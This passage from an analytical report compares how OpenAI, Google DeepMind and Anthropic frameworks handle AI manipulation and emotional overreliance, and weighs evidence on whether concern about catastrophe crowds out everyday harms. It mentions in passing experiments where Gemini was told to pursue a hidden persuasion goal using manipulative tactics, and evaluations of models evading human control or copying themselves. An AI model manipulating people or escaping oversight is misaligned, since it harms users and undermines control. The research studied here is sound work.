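| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful: experiments measure changes of opinion, not violence | Doubtful: the harm may take months to appear |
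| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches the definition of severe harm | Can pass, but a stolen election counts only through the deaths or losses it causes | Passes only if OpenAI adds up separate cases |
| Net new | Impossible with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost, or for the same attacker | Probably passes: one person could hold tailored conversations with millions | Unclear: people grew attached to older chatbots, but in smaller numbers |
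| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that no feasible measure can remedy | A bank run passes, but a slow loss of trust may not | Probably fails: it develops slowly, and the company can change the product |

The fifth test excludes only harms that are both gradual and reversible, because the word "or" joins its two conditions. A gradual harm that nobody could reverse would pass, and so would a sudden one that people could later reverse.

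Many diffuse harms fail the test of being irremediable, although the result depends on what counts as a remedy. Overreliance fails if a remedy only has to prevent further harm, because OpenAI can retrain a chatbot that encourages dependence. Some of it passes if a remedy has to undo the harm already done, because retraining does nothing for a user who has died and may not do much for one who has lost several years of friendships.

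Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe raises a different problem, because the smaller losses leading up to it might each look repairable. An irreversible collapse of public trust would pass the fifth test, but OpenAI could have good reason to exclude the risk every year until it was too late to prevent the collapse.

A risk has to pass all five tests to get on the list, whereas on a risk matrix high severity can make up for low likelihood. A slow, reversible harm to 100 million people would therefore be left off, even though a sudden one that gravely injured 5,000 could be included.

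### OpenAI's reasons and the criticism

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, but did not say which one they failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and cited its work on a technical standard for showing where content comes from and its support for legislation on the same subject in Florida and California. More generally, it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

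That last point is a fair reason to keep the list short. The argument about society is weaker because it concerns who should respond to a risk, while the tests are supposed to establish how dangerous the risk is. Biological weapons also need a response from society, yet biology is still a tracked category. The same framework commits OpenAI to contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness if a model becomes critically dangerous in biology.

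In its updated safety framework, OpenAI no longer classed mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Fortune's headline reported (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI still prohibited political manipulation and investigated it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but wrote that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He also reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to assess the argument, recommended restoring persuasion at least as a "research category". The suggestion is a good one, though one chatbot's answer is poor evidence for it. OpenAI had just created research categories for capabilities that fail the five tests but could still contribute to severe harm. It placed nuclear and radiological threats there, partly because it cannot fully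 study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. Persuasion is also hard to measure, so a research category seems to suit it. That would have committed OpenAI to developing better tests for persuasion without having to treat it the way it treats biological weapons.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google calls its main capability thresholds "critical capability levels". In September 2025, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if its conversations with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations that Google has identified. The change must also be reasonably likely to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

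Google does not quantify "severe" and calls the level exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) present the level in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* as a way to apply the company's earlier research on manipulation.

The word "substantially" leaves unclear whether small average changes in opinion count when their combined effect is large. Suppose 10 million voters discuss a two-candidate election with a model instructed to favour one side, and one voter in 100 switches to that side. That is 100,000 people, and the gap between the candidates changes by 200,000 votes, or 2 percentage points of the total. The model has barely affected the average voter but could have decided the election. A threshold would need to be based on the combined effect, rather than on how far each person's opinion moves, to catch this.

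Google also limits the level to misuse, in which someone deliberately uses the model to manipulate others. The level therefore excludes cases where a user gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot without anyone intending it. Google says its other responsibility practices cover risks outside the framework.

#### Slowness as a reason for lighter security

For each critical level, Google recommends how well companies should protect a model against theft. For manipulation, it recommended level 2 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. It argued against more costly protection because the harm develops relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

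These are much the same features that count against listing manipulation in OpenAI's framework. Under OpenAI's fifth test, a slow, remediable harm is a reason to leave the risk off the list. Google keeps the risk on the list and considers its slowness when deciding how much protection it warrants. Google's method seems better suited to a risk register, since speed and reversibility affect which response makes sense, and a company can take them into account without deleting the entry.

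The next version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out in April. It kept the wording of the manipulation level but raised the recommended security to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Weapons and cyber attacks got the same increase, so the security levels do not rank manipulation below them.

The revision also introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant harm that falls short of severe. Google set these levels for weapons and for AI systems that might evade human control, but not for manipulation. It says it may add more levels.

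#### Testing manipulation on people

When Google announced the new level, a spokesperson told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an early evaluation with 610 participants in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot that researchers had instructed to change participants' minds and allowed to use manipulative techniques if needed. Others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers then checked whether participants' opinions had changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause.

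Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than the previous model. Google concluded that the new model had not reached the critical level or come near the "alert threshold", an earlier warning point. The report does not say how large an effect would have triggered the alert, so outsiders cannot tell how close it came.

A larger project followed in March 2026, when *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reported nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The participants considered public policies, fictitious investment funds or fictitious food supplements. One of three groups saw information cards that favoured one option. The other two talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting an option. The researchers explicitly told the model to use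 manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, on one of these two groups, and told it not to deceive people or invent facts when talking to the other.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked it to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they had not. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they influenced people, and each outperformed the cards on three of the four measures.

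Results on other subjects were less consistent. Explicit manipulation did strengthen more people's existing views about investments. On health, the version without explicit manipulation strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

These findings make it harder to set a threshold for manipulation. A company cannot simply count manipulative phrases, because a model that uses more of them is not necessarily more influential. Some participants may also have changed their minds because of good arguments, so not every change of mind can be treated as harm. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy."

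The experiments were also far removed from severe harm because, for ethical reasons, the researchers could risk only trivial harm, such as a participant giving up part of a small bonus. They chose this partly because low-level harm to individuals might add up to large-scale harm to society. The study is therefore relevant to diffuse harm as well as catastrophe, but it does not show how the small effects would add up. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

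### Manipulation returns in OpenAI's governance framework

In 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* put harmful manipulation back on one of the company's risk lists. The framework explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code, and it names manipulation as a systemic risk along with the code's other three compulsory risks. The definition focuses on strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. A user's growing attachment to a chatbot would not fit this definition unless the model was strategically encouraging it.

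OpenAI says in its announcement that the older framework remains the foundation of its approach, so the company now has two different lists.

| Framework | Is manipulation listed? | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness (2025) | No | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Governance (2026) | Yes, without defined tiers | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident |
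| Google, Frontier Safety (2026) | Yes, with one exploratory level | "Severe scale", with no figure |

Like the Preparedness Framework, the governance framework gives no maximum probability for such harm.

The lower figures cover smaller disasters, but the words "single incident" make diffuse harm harder to include. If AI-generated propaganda provoked a riot that killed 60 people, the deaths would exceed the governance framework's figure but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's. If it inspired 2,000 separate murders over a year, the deaths could meet the Preparedness Framework's figure but not the governance framework's, because no single incident would kill enough people. OpenAI defines systemic risks to "include" harm from a single incident, which does not rule out the murders, but it gives no figure for harm spread across many incidents.

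OpenAI has also assessed manipulation less fully than the other three risks on its list. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, but says it is still at an early stage with manipulation. It describes tiers of increasingly dangerous models for each of the other three risks, while the manipulation entry refers to "this risk tier" without describing one.

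The code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI's document is a public summary, so a fuller version could contain these tiers. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on what a group of accounts does over time, but with monitoring alone, OpenAI could discover that a model is too persuasive to release only after releasing it.

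### Counting emotionally reliant users

Emotional overreliance fits none of these lists well, yet OpenAI has published figures on how common it may be. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

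0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

The rate is small, but it amounts to 1.2 million people, about the population of a large city. A measurement error of 0.05 percentage points would raise or lower that total by 400,000.

Errors of that size are easy to make when a condition is rare. Suppose 0.1% of users are attached and the detection method finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. The measured rate would be 0.15%, and a third of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. A method that missed many cases would make the figure too low.

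Even a perfect count of attached users would not show how many people were harmed. Some attached users may feel better for the conversations, and others may have been isolated before they turned to ChatGPT. Other users may be harmed without showing any sign that OpenAI looks for. The weekly figure also cannot be multiplied by 52 to get an annual one, because many of the same people may be counted every week.

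To find out whether signs of attachment lead to harm, OpenAI would need to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot. If one in 600 of the 1.2 million users suffered a grave injury because of their attachment, that would be 2,000 people, enough to count as "thousands" under OpenAI's definition of severe harm if it added up separate cases. Nobody knows whether the true share is close to that.

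OpenAI did respond by adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. It reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply, such as encouraging users to keep up their relationships with other people, in 97% of difficult test conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. The owner of an overreliance entry can track these results, but they measure the model's replies and not what happens to users afterwards.

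### Anthropic's common description of harms

OpenAI and Google mostly decide first whether a risk is severe enough for a special framework. Anthropic tried to describe everyday and catastrophic harms in the same terms in *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (April 2025). It considers physical, psychological, economic, and societal impacts, as well as impacts on individual autonomy. For each, it looks at factors such as the harm's likelihood, scale, and duration, whom it affects, how much AI contributes to it, and whether the company can feasibly reduce it.

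An AI-assisted pandemic would have mainly physical, economic and societal effects. Emotional overreliance would affect psychological health and autonomy, two areas that are easy to miss. For instance, the severity scale used by the panel of 272 experts had no category for psychological harm. Mass manipulation could affect all five areas. A company can also use duration and feasibility to record that a harm is gradual or reversible without removing it from consideration.

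Anthropic's framework does not rank the harms. It has no scores, weights or rule for comparing a small loss of autonomy for a million people with a small chance of a million deaths. Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate policy for catastrophic risks that sets out the safeguards its most capable models need. A register could use the framework's five kinds of impact as column headings, but its owner would still have to decide how much weight to give each column.

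## Whether attention to catastrophe crowds out everyday harms

OpenAI set a high bar for severe harm partly to keep attention on the worst risks. Critics of the debate about human extinction think those risks already get too much attention, because talk of a future catastrophe draws concern and money away from the harm AI is doing now. Others complain that a steady flow of recorded incidents makes an unprecedented catastrophe look unimportant.

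Both complaints are about crowding out, which happens when one class of risk takes attention, money or a place on a list from another. Crowding out is hard to establish. A government that spends less on fairness may have moved the money to biosecurity, or it may just have lost interest in fairness.

### Who makes each complaint

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The next month, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. The House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact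 prevent cultural imposition*.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects other versions of this argument. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees existential risk as a diversion created by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, one of those companies, also wanted attention on current problems. David Thorstad argues that companies use extinction risk to look responsible and to reduce the pressure on them over harms they already cause.

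Swoboda and colleagues then break the argument into steps. Talk of extinction is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy discussions, let companies steer public debate towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for future systems. If it does all this, it distracts from present harm. On investment, the researchers accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise, and the release of ChatGPT could explain both. More investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk. This is a good objection to the argument as critics usually make it, but it doesn't show that crowding out never happens. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

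*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, reports the opposite complaint. Six speakers argued that people become complacent because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, and that humanity tends to respond only to immediate crises. One argued that speculation obscures present harm. The counts depend on whose arguments the study included, so they do not show which view is more common or which is right.

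Catastrophic or everyday risks could lose public concern, research and funding, legal protection, or a place on a list. Evidence about one of these losses may be of little use in judging the others. For example, a ministry with one vacancy has to choose whether the new employee will work on bias or bioweapons, even though voters can worry about both at once.

### Public concern after reading about extinction

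The best evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the US. The second, that May, had 1,500 each in the US and the UK, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the US.

One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

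Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI, mainly on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P-value accounts for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant.

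| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
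| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Six of the other seven estimates are also positive, whereas they should mostly be negative if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. Participants in every group of the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and as roughly equal in impact.

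Only one of the seven estimates is negative, and it is the largest in magnitude. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. However, all its participants were American, while half of those in the second were British, so it does not rule out a small effect in the UK.

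Hoes and Gilardi conclude that their results give no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right for public opinion over a short period. But participants saw five headlines once, whereas the critics worry about years of news coverage and lobbying. The main questions also let people rate every risk highly, but an official who rates both bias and bioweapons at 9 out of 10 could still have money for only one project.

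In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction of individuals, but not as settling the effect on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

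### Research and funding

An informal check in late 2023 found little sign that extinction risk, which had become a prominent topic that spring, had crowded out current harms. The evidence came from search data, social media followers, grants, new policies and a comparison with environmentalism. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to those focused on current harms.

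The search data gave mixed results. When Google searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. For most other topics, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. These estimates depend on the assumption that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

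Prominent critics of current AI systems also gained Twitter followers faster during the extinction coverage. This may have been because of the general boom in AI, or because the critics were arguing about extinction. If it was because they were arguing about extinction, they would have become better known without drawing more attention to bias.

Grants are more direct evidence of crowding out. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so the 2023 decision may have reflected earlier priorities. Nobody knows how much the foundation would have given without news coverage of extinction risk.

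Environmentalism isn't a clear precedent for crowding out either. Air pollution kills people now, while climate change could do far more damage later. Rich countries seem to have turned to climate change after bringing air pollution under better control, but concern about the climate could still have slowed work on pollution.

#### Newer figures on papers and grants

*Whose Safety?* (2026) provides more recent publication data, sorting AI ethics and safety papers by subject. From 2020 to 2025, fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers and privacy near 22%. Safety research changed much more. Work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%, while work on robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical subject, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

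The stable share for fairness does not rule out crowding out, because it is a share of ethics papers only. Suppose a conference published 100 ethics papers and 100 safety papers one year, and 200 ethics papers and 800 safety papers five years later. If fairness stayed at 40% of ethics papers, the number of fairness papers would double from 40 to 80, but their share of the total would fall from 20% to 8%. Fairness would have been crowded out only if the extra safety papers used money and researchers that would otherwise have gone to fairness.

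Unequal government funding is not enough to show crowding out either. The British government's Fairness Innovation Challenge provided just over £465,000 for four projects, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces up to £300 million for using AI against biological threats, more than 600 times as much. The larger figure includes commitments from companies, and a biology laboratory may cost more than a study of hiring software. The gap does show that fairness was a small item, but it would be evidence of crowding out only if officials had chosen between the two projects or had cut one to pay for the other.

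### Laws and places on a list

The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 gives the critics some support, because three of its four discussions about risk concerned potential catastrophes and only one covered harms to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers replied that other international and domestic processes were already dealing with those harms.

In the US, by contrast, President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses even though the risk of extinction had been in the news for months. President Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office, as Meyer reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025). The order had also covered safety tests for the most powerful models, so its loss shows that a change of government can set back work on both kinds of risk, which is hard to explain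 as competition between them.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used to accept the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's policy work, despite being reluctant to cooperate.

Catastrophic risks can most clearly crowd out everyday harms when they compete for limited room on a list, as when a meeting covers only the ten risks that score highest on a matrix. The EU's code of practice is a weaker example, because its list had no fixed number of places when the drafters made assessing discrimination optional. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list is a better example, because the company meant the list to be selective.

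### The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

The British government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study both catastrophic and everyday AI risks. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four priorities for its testing: dangerous uses of AI, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and psychological harm. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

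On 14 February 2025, the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on "the most serious risks", such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned that bias had been excluded and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address the harms it had left out.

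Three explanations are possible, and each should have left different evidence.

| Explanation | What should have happened | What did happen |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks crowded out bias | Staff or money moved from bias to catastrophic risks | The government announced a new team on crime but gave no figures for staff or money moved from bias |
| Political priorities changed | The institute dropped politically contentious subjects but kept other everyday harms | It dropped bias and freedom of speech, kept manipulation and added overreliance |
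| The government divided the work differently | Another body took over bias, with enough money to do the job | The minister named a small grant scheme, which ended the next month, and work on AI assurance |

#### What the institute kept

The AI Security Institute's later work does not fit the first explanation well, although the words "most serious risks" make it plausible. The institute's new criminal misuse team covers fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which are already happening. *Our Research Agenda* also includes a programme on manipulation and emotional bonds with chatbots. The institute plans to study whether people who ask AI for advice about health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off, so the programme's scope includes overreliance on medical advice.

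A second programme, on societal resilience, began in 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the programme's priorities as critical overreliance, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and financial instability. "Critical overreliance" mainly means dependence on AI in places such as power grids, where mistakes could cause a disaster. Researchers may find it easier to get an everyday harm onto a security institute's agenda when they can describe it as a possible catastrophe.

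Some accounts of the change are therefore too sweeping. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states that the institute excluded bias, discrimination and broader societal harms. The paper is right about bias, but the institute still studies several other harms to society. For example, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The report also describes tests of whether models can copy themselves, although Meyer wrote at the time of the change that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI escaping human control.

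#### Politics or a division of labour

The timing of the renaming supports a political explanation. In the same week, the UK joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration from an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance had spoken against excessive caution. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described the renaming as part of an effort to align more closely with the US, and Meyer interpreted it similarly. The mention of freedom of speech also supports a political explanation, because it was not among the institute's original testing priorities and ruling it out would have freed few researchers for other work.

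This evidence is circumstantial, and the government gave a different account. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was already dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations use AI safely and responsibly.

The grant scheme was a weak replacement because it ended in March 2025, a month after the letter, and DSIT's report on the results names no successor. Its projects had been useful. In one, researchers gave nine language models almost identical CVs with different names and found racial and gender bias in how the models ranked the applicants. The UK's equality and data protection regulators say they are continuing their own work on AI, so there is some division of labour. But the regulators already had those duties, and the government did not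 announce any money for them to take over the institute's work.

A change in political priorities, along with some division of labour, seems the best explanation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that ministers created the institute without legislation, which made its remit easy for them to change.

Staff and budget records could settle much of this. If researchers who had been testing for bias moved to weapons or loss of control, work on catastrophic risks did crowd out work on bias. If they moved to the department's assurance team and took their funding with them, the government divided the work between the institute and the department. The institute may also have had hardly any bias researchers to move. In the press release, Kyle says the institute's work "won't change", although Meyer reports that the institute had invited grant applications on societal risks.

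### Whether incidents displace preparation for catastrophes

No published study appears to measure the opposite effect, in which current incidents take attention or money from preparation for rare catastrophes. *Why They Disagree* records people claiming that this happens but does not test the claim.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could provide a first test, because one group read only about immediate risks. If those headlines lowered people's concern about extinction, that would support the claim. Hoes and Gilardi chart every group's ratings but discuss only the effects of the extinction headlines. They have published their data, so others could check.

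*Position* (2026), a paper on how governments verify safety claims, describes an institutional shift away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. Its evidence includes the renaming of the British institute, the replacement of its American counterpart, and the change in the titles of international summits from "Safety" to "Action" and then "Impact". But it attributes each change to its own cause and does not blame everyday incidents.

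Some recent incidents have instead drawn attention to potentially catastrophic risks. The hacks by AI agents that led the European Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, drew attention to cyber offence and loss of control. A run of discrimination cases might affect priorities differently. A ministry could test this by recording how many hours its staff spend on each entry in the register, then checking whether they spend fewer on rare catastrophes in the months after a scandal over biased software.
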